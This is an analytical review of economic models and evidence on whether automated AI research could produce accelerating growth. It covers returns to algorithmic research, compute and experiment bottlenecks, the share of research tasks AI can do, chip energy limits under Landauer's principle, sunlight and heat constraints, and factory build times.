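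The feedback through chips is stronger but slower. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that each kind of feedback could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for algorithms, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgments, not estimates from data. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, but a better chip has to be made in a factory, and a new factory takes years to build.

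Cunningham and colleagues note that a similar process can happen within a single company. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. This is already happening, although investors still fund much of AI companies' spending. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated their full condition with this feedback included, which requires five more elasticities, such as how much a company's budget grows when its models improve.

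### Progress that stays inside AI research

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce goods and services. The feedback needs only the narrow ones, so an AI system could get steadily better at making AI training cheaper while improving slowly at nursing or negotiating.

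Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows 26% faster after each doubling, as at r = 1.5, but each doubling improves the broad capabilities that the economy needs only half as much as the previous one did. Those capabilities then improve at 1.26 × 0.5, or 63%, of their earlier pace after each doubling, even as algorithmic progress accelerates.

This could happen because algorithms are easier to check than most work. An AI agent that changes a training program can measure within hours whether the program runs faster, and then learn from the result. Mathematics and much of programming have the same advantage. In biology, checking a result may take months of laboratory work, and in management there may never be a clear result to check. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about data, noting that AI systems can generate their own practice problems in coding but need slow and costly feedback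 from the physical world in other fields.

Progress in narrow capabilities could also spread to others. A system built to score well on research benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with nursing as well as programming. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, but they do not rule out such spillovers.

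When hardware complements software, a fixed stock of hardware would limit output even if AI had broad capabilities. An explosion in algorithmic efficiency could then bring only a one-time gain in GDP until the economy builds more machines.

### Where better algorithms run out

With a constant r, the equation allows efficiency to rise forever, but a calculation always needs some minimum amount of compute. As algorithms approach that minimum, further research yields less and less, and r must fall below one. Chan and colleagues accept this and leave open how far away the minimum is.

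If the best possible algorithms were 1,000 times as efficient as today's, the path at r = 1.5 would reach them in about 20 months. The same chips could then run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, but there would be no better algorithms left to find. After that, AI labor would grow only as fast as companies added and improved chips, so the accelerating growth in efficiency would have only a level effect, though a very large one.

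Some limits would appear much sooner, because training a model involves many separate processes. Suppose a training run uses half its compute on one process and half on another, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, the other would still use half the original amount, so overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress looks self-sustaining until the process that AI cannot improve uses most of the compute. An individual process can also have a low ceiling. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

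Cunningham and colleagues report that since 2019, better algorithms have cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700, so the overall ceiling on algorithmic gains was not close then. We can infer little from this about how much room remains, because the easiest improvements may have come first.

The ceiling may also depend on compute. Studies find that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 10 units, capability rises until efficiency also reaches 10, then stays at 100 however much the algorithms improve.

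But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. If compute stayed scarce for long, people or AI systems could look instead for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

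## Whether people or compute hold back automated research

The equation behind an intelligence explosion includes the number of researchers but not the compute they need for experiments. To find out whether a new training method works, an AI company has to train a model with it, which takes chips and time. In the hardware-software model, researchers supply the instructions, and the chips that run the experiments supply the physical action. If experiments are scarce and ideas are a poor substitute for them, a million automated researchers may learn little more than a thousand would.

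Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of chips in research: experimental compute runs the tests, inference compute runs the AI researchers, and training compute produces the next model. A company with too little inference compute has few AI researchers. With too little experimental compute, its researchers wait for results, and with too little training compute, their good ideas do not become a more capable model.

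### How companies divide their chips

Experiments probably use most of the chips. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work outside final training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of open models.

How much compute goes to running AI researchers is much less certain. OpenAI's reported 100-fold rise in the share used to run coding models implies only that the share started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If it started at 0.1%, it had reached 10% by July 2026.

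### When a shortage of experiments stops the feedback

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine researchers and experimental compute in the same kind of formula that joins hardware and software. They hold chips fixed and let the number of AI researchers rise with algorithmic efficiency. Whether progress speeds up depends on σ, which here measures how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute. In the table, r is the returns to research and γ is the weight on experimental compute.

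| Elasticity between researchers and experimental compute | Progress speeds up if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r is above 1/(1 − γ) |
| Below 1 | new ideas get easier to find as knowledge grows |

The last condition is hard to meet. If ideas got easier to find, human researchers alone could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The middle row depends on γ. Ho and Whitfill set it to compute's share of research spending at leading companies, which they estimate at about two thirds. Returns to research would then have to exceed 3, but the central estimates for AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Ho and Whitfill also calculated returns for OpenAI since the launch of ChatGPT. Each year, training efficiency roughly tripled while spending on compute grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. Weighting the two inputs by cost gives an r of about 0.96, which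 is below one even before allowing for fixed chips.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gives an earlier and much lower estimate of compute's weight, 0.20, because pay made up about 80% of the value added by US research and development organizations. With that weight, the threshold for r would be 1.25, inside the range of central estimates. But the figure uses 2017 data on research organizations in general, and a company that trains leading AI models spends far more of its budget on chips.

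### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how much companies raised compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to pay.

Whitfill and Wu's data contain 27 observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from a business database and compute prices from chip rental rates. Pay comes from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. No company publishes its research compute over time, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year.

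The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Replacing compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models gives an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

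The results differ because computation got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of computation falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a test at 1% of the size of the largest run costs ten times as much as before. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute over the period. If they were buying computation, they moved toward the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. If they were buying large experiments, they spent a larger share on an input whose price was rising faster than wages, as they would if the two were complements.

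The estimate near zero is less reliable than it looks. Research compute is assumed to be a third of training compute throughout these data, so the number of large experiments per company never changes, and only headcount and prices vary. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. They also count it against their baseline that the result changes when they add training compute to the equation. But because of the fixed ratio, adding training compute would probably overturn any estimate.

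The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the sample and to how the price of compute is calculated. Starting the sample in 2020 lowers σ to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, the threshold between substitutes and complements. With a standard error of about 0.1, it is also consistent with a σ of exactly one.

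The one-third ratio also seems to conflict with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to work outside final training runs. The sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, because the method uses changes over time. But if companies shifted compute toward experiments over the decade, both estimates of σ would be wrong.

### How large a useful experiment has to be

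Whether better algorithms can make up for a fixed stock of chips depends on what kind of model ideas must be tested on. If a model with a fixed level of ability is enough, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles both the number of tests and the number of AI researchers. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and progress speeds up if r is above one, as in the simple equation. Forethought makes a version of this argument, noting that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

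Suppose instead that a test is informative only if it uses a certain fraction of the compute in the largest training run. Better algorithms then don't increase the number of informative tests that a fixed stock of chips can run, so if σ is below one, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing.

The truth may be in between. If σ is below one, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the number of tests. With r at 1.5, progress would still speed up if each improvement that let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers also let them run about 1.6 times as many tests.

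#### The case that cheaper tests are enough

Davidson (2025) argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that algorithmic progress may not require experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Over the previous ten years, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments fell. If they were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. Companies may have managed by extrapolating from smaller tests.

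Davidson also asks how fast progress could become if a company had unlimited researchers but only today's chips. If compute and researchers have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.71, typical of estimates for manufacturing, caps progress at about six times its current pace, and an elasticity of 0.83 caps it at 32 times. He finds a limit below ten times implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better tests, stop unpromising ones early and tune every part of the training process. He bases this view on discussions with AI researchers rather than measurements.

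The cap depends heavily on the weight given to compute. If that weight is two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the cap drops from 32 times to about eight at an elasticity of 0.83, and from six to just under three at 0.71. One reader of Davidson's post objected to the formula itself because, applied to a company with today's staff and an abacus, it implies that modern chips would speed up research only about fourfold. The formula gives sensible answers only if we know how scarce compute already is, and nobody has measured that.

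Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that case, fixed chips would matter little until AI had multiplied research labor by around 100,000. He gave a 10–40% chance that better algorithms could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year, without more hardware.

#### The case that large experiments are essential

Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the improvements that add most to large models take the most compute to find and confirm. If that holds generally, a company with a fixed supply of chips can keep finding improvements, but mostly minor ones.

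The most detailed evidence for this view comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that others in the literature add less than another tenfold, which puts the total at small scale below 100-fold.

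Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the type of network it replaced. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute. To reach a more demanding one, it needed a twenty-ninth. They extrapolated this widening gap to the training runs of 2023 and added the effect of a better balance between model size and training data. Their reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360-fold:

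| Source of the gain | Efficiency multiple |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else | about 2.6 |

The first two rows account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this growth, more than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain why algorithms seemed to improve so regularly. If so, algorithms would improve much more slowly at a company that stopped adding chips.

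A clear weakness of the method is that it extrapolates from models with at most about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to leading models with many billions. The reconstructed 3,360-fold gain is also well short of 22,000.

Their evidence also partly supports the other side. The Transformer's advantage matters at scale, but its widening lead was already visible in tiny models, so a researcher with a few chips who thought to test the design could have noticed it. Small tests can also get a trend wrong. A 2020 rule for balancing model size and data put too little of the compute into data, and later researchers traced part of the error to the small models the rule was based on.

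Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They write that the limited data rule out an explosion driven by algorithms alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow that way.

### How much research still needs people

Even with unlimited chips, the tasks that only people can do would limit research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* works out this side of the problem, and deliberately leaves out compute for experiments and training. In its model, L is the number of human researchers, X is the work of AI researchers measured in human equivalents, and α is the share of research tasks that AI can do (here α has nothing to do with the weight on hardware). Tasks are complements, with an elasticity σ below one. Research capacity is then

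R = [α^(1/σ) × X^θ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^θ]^(1/θ), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ

As AI labor grows without limit, research capacity R approaches L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). Capacity also can't exceed L + X, the total supply of labor. For a laboratory with 100 human researchers and σ = 0.5, the limit with unlimited AI labor is 100/(1 − α)².

| Tasks that AI can do | Capacity with AI labor worth 1,000 people | With AI labor worth 100,000 people | With unlimited AI labor |
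|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 364 | 400 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,099 | 9,251 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1,100 | about 92,600 | 1,000,000 |

In the top row, a hundred times as much AI labor raises capacity by only a tenth, because the people doing the other half of the tasks are already the limit. In the left-hand column, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% adds almost no capacity, because the laboratory has too little AI labor to cover them. Large gains require both automating more tasks and adding more AI labor.

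A more capable system raises the ceiling that human work places on research, and more efficient algorithms supply the AI labor to approach it. With chips and human staff fixed, progress keeps speeding up only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the AI labor that the chips can supply and the ceiling. AI never takes over all of the research in this model, but an explosion is still possible because the share left to people can shrink fast enough to keep raising the ceiling.

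#### Putting numbers on both conditions

The paper pools four estimates of how quickly algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed task, and finds that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold. Whether the ratio exceeds the threshold depends on how one counts research input. If input had tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for staff and experimental chips, the ratio would be 0.84.

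Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. The paper uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, and the paper attributes 46% of that growth to algorithms. It then assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, it estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. The return on capability comes to 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

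Based on these numbers, AI labor is the more likely limit. In simulations that vary all the inputs, efficiency has the lower return in 80% of cases. Both returns exceed one in 49% of cases, but according to the paper, this figure should not be read as the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress is by far the largest source of uncertainty, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of about ten.

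The capability estimate depends on an uncertain link between METR's tasks and real research. METR chose tasks that it could time and score, whereas deciding which problem to work on may take a researcher months and has no clear score. If such work makes up a large part of long tasks, AI may automate the remainder more slowly than the horizon suggests. The result holds under either of two pessimistic assumptions alone. The return is still about 1.4 with either the lowest value in the paper's range for the share automated per doubling or perfectly complementary tasks, but it falls to about 0.5 with both.

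### What companies report about AI in research

The companies' own figures point to rapid automation, but outsiders can check very few of them. Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI reports that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google reports that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Neither of these two statements gives the share of the work that AI does.

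Anthropic has gone further by sorting its model research into 378 categories of task, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI has automated each. It publishes only the totals, so nobody else can calculate how quickly the human share is shrinking in each category. In August 2026, AI did 26% of this work with only high-level supervision. As an illustration, if AI could do exactly 26% of tasks and people had to do the rest, the formula with σ at 0.61, the paper's baseline, would limit research to about 2.2 times the capacity of the human staff, even with unlimited AI labor. The real ceiling may be higher, since AI also helps with work that people lead.

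The companies' tests show where people are still needed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people complete in hours or days. Unlike optimization, which gives an agent a score to improve, debugging often requires it to work out what went wrong.

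### Tests that would settle more of the question

It is hard to separate the effects of people and compute in past data, because companies added both at the same time. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. They also propose testing whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. A commenter on their article doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and suggested studying why particular research tasks resist automation.

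A cheaper option from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would reveal σ. Suppose a manager expects 20% more progress from doubling researchers, 30% more from doubling compute, and 100% more from doubling both. The separate gains multiply to 1.56 (1.2 × 1.3), less than the factor of 2 from doubling both, so the inputs are complements. With an elasticity of one, the separate gains would multiply to 2, as gains of 26% and 59% do. Managers might guess badly, but they see the trade-off more closely than outsiders do.

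*ResearchGym* is one of several 2026 benchmarks that measure how AI agents use limited compute. Its agents worked on real AI research problems, made most of their gains early and usually stopped improving after about nine hours. After that, they used much of their compute for retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments. More chips would have done little for these agents, which needed better judgment about what to try.

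*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found a closer link between compute and results. Across 312 runs, comparing each agent and model only with itself, the rank correlation between compute used and score was 0.55. Compute may not have caused the better scores, since an agent may continue because its search is going well. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their budget still completed all 40 experiments that counted, by choosing methods that needed less compute.

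Newer tests can separate the effect of judgment from that of resources. *TasteVal* (2026) gives an AI researcher 40 hours on a single chip and a separate agent to write the code, then compares its choice of experiments with human experts' choices. Every run has the same budget, so differences in score depend more on judgment. *RSIGym* (2026) lets the experimenter change the total budget while keeping the problem fixed, which shows how an agent's results scale with compute.

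Such budgets are tiny compared with those of leading companies, so these tests cannot show whether an idea that works on one chip will also work in the largest training runs. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their own proposal has the same problem. Very few organizations can afford to test an algorithm in a full-scale training run.

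## Energy, chips and other physical limits on hardware

An AI company can buy more chips, but the economy as a whole has to make them. In the hardware-software model, the growth rate is constant once machines can do every essential task, because new ideas improve only the software. Whether the growth rate could keep rising depends on whether ideas can also improve the machines, and for how long.

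### Growth when ideas improve machines too

One change makes growth in the model rise without bound. Suppose that knowledge, A, also raises the work that each unit of capital does, by a factor A^η, where η measures how much ideas help hardware and A starts at one. Once software is plentiful, capital grows at

g = s × a_X × α_K × A^η − δ

If η is zero, the growth rate is constant, as before. If η is positive, the growth rate rises with the stock of ideas. In the earlier example of the automated workshop, 100 machines made 120 machines' worth of goods a year, and the stock of machines grew by 25%. If better designs let each machine do twice as much work, the same 100 machines make 240 machines' worth. A quarter of that is 60 new machines, five of which replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 55%. Doubling each machine's output again raises growth to 115%.

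If knowledge grows by a steady 1.5% a year and η is 1, the work per machine doubles every 47 years. Growth keeps rising, but output stays finite at every date. Now suppose research is automated, laboratory equipment is its scarce input, and ideas improve that equipment as much as they improve factory equipment. Knowledge and capital then grow in proportion, because both depend on the same improving machines. Ignoring depreciation, both grow at g₀ × A^η, where g₀ is the starting rate, and output becomes infinite after 1/(η × g₀) years. The table uses a starting rate of 25%.

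| η | Work per machine after a tenfold rise in ideas | Years until output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | never |
| 0.1 | 1.26 times | 40 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 8 |
| 1 | 10 times | 4 |

Even a weak effect of ideas on machines leads to infinite output within a lifetime if it never fades. Growiec rejects the assumption that this effect, η, stays positive permanently, because the work machines do per unit of energy cannot improve forever. The chip term in Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth plays a similar role to η.

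### Landauer's limit and the room left in chips

For many physical tasks, the minimum energy is easy to calculate. Lifting a tonne by ten meters takes at least 98 kilojoules, so a hoist that already turns 90% of its electricity into lifting can cut its electricity use by at most 10%.

Growiec cites *The physical limits to economic growth by R&D funded innovation*, in which Beaudreau and Lightfoot (2015) criticize economists for modeling the growth from research as unbounded. They point out that growth has stayed well below its postwar pace, although world research spending reached $1.3 trillion in 2011. That is weak evidence of a physical limit, since growth would also be slow if ideas were getting harder to find.

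Present chips use far more energy than physics requires for computing. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B × T × ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, that is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. For example, when an AND gate outputs 0, the information about which of three possible input pairs it received is lost.

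Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how close CMOS chips, the standard type, could get to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. (Their figure for the limit, 4 × 10^−21 joules, omits the factor of ln 2.) They compared the limit with Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes 7 × 10^−13 joules, enough to erase about 250 million bits at that limit.

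The true gap is smaller because a single operation needs many switches. Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient 4-bit multiplier would switch at least 30 transistors per calculation. A 16-bit multiplier would need roughly 16 times as many, or about 480.

| | Energy per 16-bit operation | Improvement on the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7 × 10^−13 joules | 1 |
| Estimated best for CMOS chips | 3.4 × 10^−15 joules | 207 times |
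| 480 switches, each at Landauer's limit | 1.4 × 10^−18 joules | about 500,000 times |

Most of the gap between the last two rows comes from reliability and wiring. A transistor that used the minimum energy to hold a bit would often lose it to random heat, and a reliable one needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much energy. Every signal also has to charge a wire, and the charge needed per unit length hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Shorter wires and lower voltages would both reduce wire energy. That energy scales with the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would reduce it 49-fold, though 0.1 volts is the lowest value that Ho and colleagues consider realistic.

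The 207-fold estimate is the middle of a range, and one standard deviation either way runs from about 40-fold to about 1,000-fold. The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years. Hardware-augmenting progress in chips could therefore continue for a couple of decades and still be temporary, as Growiec expects.

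#### What better chips would do for growth

Chips are only part of hardware. Suppose that hardware combines chips and all other machines with equal weights, and that only chips improve. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, making chips 207 times better raises total hardware 1.99-fold and growth in the workshop from 25% to 55%. If the elasticity is one, hardware rises 14-fold and growth exceeds 400%. The remaining room for chips to improve therefore matters a great deal only if computing can substitute for other machines, such as cranes and ovens.

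The thermodynamic argument also has a gap. Thermodynamics limits the work a machine does per unit of energy, but the growth formula depends on work per unit of capital. A machine that runs twice as fast on twice the electricity does more work per unit of capital, with no gain in energy efficiency. *Hardware and software* treats energy as free and unlimited, so its equations allow machines to keep improving this way. Growiec's argument holds only if energy is scarce. Other physical limits may also apply, such as the speed of light. Light travels only 16 centimeters in one H100 clock cycle, so designers cannot spread a chip out indefinitely to keep it cool.

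#### Energy and the price of computing

Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in August 2023 and its electricity at about $3,000 over five years. If chips became free, computing at the same energy efficiency would cost one eleventh as much. If they also became 207 times more energy-efficient, it would cost about 1/2,300 as much. Hanson's 45% growth relies on computer prices halving every two years. At that pace, prices would reach this limit in about 22 years unless energy also became cheaper.

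The $3,000 is far below the $30,000 of energy over three years that Erdil and Besiroglu assumed for a chip of the same price. At Ho and colleagues' electricity price, Erdil and Besiroglu's full cost of a digital worker would fall from $37,500 to about $20,000, and their formula would give growth of about 25% a year instead of 16%.

### Energy use and sunlight

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI and the economy, uses a figure for sunlight that implies about 160,000 terawatts reach Earth, or 8,000 times the world's energy use. The table shows how long energy use would take to reach 1% and 100% of the sunlight reaching Earth at three growth rates.

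| Energy use reaches | Growing 3% a year | Growing 15% a year | Growing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of sunlight (1,600 terawatts) | 148 years | 31 years | 17 years |
| All sunlight (160,000 terawatts) | 304 years | 64 years | 34 years |

If energy use grows as fast as output, an economy growing by 30% a year would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth within about 35 years. Energy use would probably grow more slowly than that. *Can Economic Growth Last?* (Do the Math, 2011) reports that the economy has grown by 5% a year since 1950, faster than energy use, partly because people got more from each unit of energy and partly because services such as finance grew. If energy use grows half as fast as output, an economy growing by 30% a year would need all the sunlight about 30 years later (middle column).

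Physicists have long made this kind of argument about ordinary growth. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that energy use growing by 2% a year would match the output of every star in the Milky Way within 2,500 years. Assuming 100 billion stars like the Sun, it would take about 2,800 years at exactly 2% a year and about 210 years at 30%. Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* concludes that physical limits may soon end continuous economic expansion. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such arguments rarely show how much growth the limits would still allow.

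By the table's rough figures, an economy whose energy use rises in step with output could grow 80-fold before it used 1% of the sunlight. At 30% a year that takes 17 years, so the limit rules out a century of 30% growth but allows a decade of it. It also allows the recent 3% growth to continue well into the next century. We can't tell from this limit alone whether growth will accelerate in the next few decades.

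#### The heat from computing

Epoch AI uses 1% of sunlight as the limit for computing because machines turn the energy they use into heat. That limit, 1,600 terawatts, is about 3 watts per square meter of Earth's surface, somewhat less than the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The limit depends on the energy source. Solar panels mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, while burning fuel, nuclear fission and fusion add new heat.

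Epoch AI sets a ceiling of 2 × 10^38 operations a year by combining 1% of sunlight with the best CMOS efficiency. In its model, usable compute levels off gradually, so only half of the installed stock is usable when that stock equals the ceiling. The ceiling counts 4-bit operations, and the same energy would provide a sixteenth as many 16-bit ones. At an estimated 10^15 operations a second for a human brain, the 16-bit total is still enough for about 400 trillion digital workers, or 50,000 for each person alive.

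Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that existing computing hardware could run about 100 million digital workers. Running about 400 trillion, or 4 million times as many, would take 58 years of compute growth at 30% a year, or 22 years if compute doubled every year.

Power could run short much sooner. An H100 performs about as many operations a second as the central estimate for the human brain, so a digital worker running on one would draw about 700 watts, before cooling. Replacing the US labor force of 165 million would take about 115 gigawatts, the output of more than 100 large nuclear reactors. One digital worker for every person on Earth would take 5.6 terawatts, more than a quarter of all the energy people use now. With chips at the estimated efficiency limit of CMOS, the same 8 billion workers would need only about 27 gigawatts. The power needed to automate work therefore depends on when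 companies do it as well as how much they automate.

### Better algorithms, better chips and more factories

AI can speed up its own progress through chips and chip factories as well as through algorithms. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, companies will probably automate work on algorithms first and chip production last.

Better algorithms can also be used on every chip a company owns, so doubling their efficiency lets the company do twice as much with its existing hardware. A new chip that is twice as fast doesn't speed up the chips already installed. Epoch AI includes this difference in its equation for effective compute, the stock of computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency.

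Suppose a company keeps 100 chips and each year replaces 30% of its remaining old ones, the depreciation rate that Epoch AI cites for computing hardware. If every replacement is twice as fast, the company's computing power is 30% above its starting level after one year, 51% after two and 66% after three. If the company also doubles its number of chips every year, 130 of its 200 chips are new after one year, and average performance per chip is up 65%. Better designs therefore spread fastest when chip production is already growing quickly.

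In a 2021 estimate that Epoch AI cites, a semiconductor plant takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. Large data centers also need cooling, power equipment and fast connections between chips, and suppliers must expand production of these.

Spending more can speed up this expansion, but at a rising price. In Epoch AI's model, the cost of adding to the compute stock, relative to its cost without delays, is

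[(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (χ × a × x)

where x is the year's additions as a share of the existing stock, a sets the strength of the delays, and χ sets how sharply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With a at 1 and χ at 3, chosen for illustration, adding 30% to the stock in a year costs 1.3 times as much per chip as it would without delays. Doubling the stock costs 2.3 times as much per chip, and quadrupling it costs seven times as much. A company that wants ten times the additions, 300% instead of 30%, has to spend more than 50 times as much.

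#### Factories that build factories

AI and robots could relieve these shortages by building the factories themselves, including those that make robots. Suppose that each factory can equip x new factories a year, and that each new one takes T years to build. If the owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out, growth settles at the continuous rate g that solves

g = x × e^(−T × g)

| New factories that each factory can equip in a year | Yearly growth if building takes two years | Yearly growth if building takes six months |
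|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% | 25% |
| 1 | 53% | 102% |
| 10 | 201% | 1,320% |

If factories take two years to build, making them 40 times as productive raises growth only about tenfold. Shortening the building time makes a large difference only when factories are productive.

The delay also prevents output from reaching infinity at a definite date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this could happen only if the time to complete one round of feedback shrank rapidly toward zero. Growth can still keep speeding up without output becoming infinite. Suppose each round takes two years, and the number of factories doubles in the first round, triples in the second, quadruples in the third, and so on. After ten years there are 720 times as many factories, and the growth rate rises in every round, but the number of factories is finite at any date. The simple equation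 with η ignores building time, so its four- and eight-year paths to infinity are far too fast for anything that depends on new factories.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the feedback could still raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it reached physical limits. By the calculation above, CMOS chips using 1% of Earth's sunlight could provide fewer than seven of these. The rest would have to come from better algorithms, other kinds of computer, or energy beyond the 1%. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* adds that the limits for algorithms and chip technology might be higher than its estimates. Estimates this far beyond experience are little help in forecasting the next 20 years, when the speed of building matters more than the distance to the limit.

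### New energy sources and new kinds of computer

Growth could rise again if a new kind of machine escaped the limits of present chips. *Hardware and software* calls this case a technological singularity. If the new machines do ω times as much work as the same quantity of ordinary capital, long-run growth becomes

g = s × a_X × ω − δ

If ω is ten times α_K, growth in the workshop jumps from 25% to 295% and then stays there. The label is misleading because this is a one-time acceleration, and growth would keep rising only if a series of such inventions followed. The paper also notes that AI systems might have to reprogram themselves for the new machines. If some essential tasks could not be moved to them, existing compute would remain scarce and the acceleration would not happen.

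Reversible computing might offer a way around Landauer's limit. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the only way to avoid the limit is to use calculations whose inputs can be reconstructed from their outputs, on circuits designed to avoid losing energy as heat. For example, an AND gate that also output both of its inputs would erase no information. Ho and colleagues leave reversible computing out of their estimate because it would require a substantial redesign of chips.

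Cheaper energy would raise growth only modestly, at least while chips are expensive. Free electricity would cut the five-year cost of an H100 by about 9%. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, making digital workers 9% cheaper raises growth from 30% to about 32%. A new source such as fusion would help more where companies cannot get enough power at any price, but fusion plants would first have to be built, and those on Earth would still add heat.

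Better computers also leave other machines unimproved, which limits how much they can raise total hardware. In the earlier example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between chips and everything else, reaching the CMOS limit raised total hardware 1.99-fold. Reversible chips that used no energy would raise it 2-fold from the same starting point.

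## What past growth, recent productivity and forecasts suggest

Physical limits would still allow decades of growth far above today's rate. History, current statistics and financial markets offer some evidence on whether automation will produce that growth.

### Growth that rose with population

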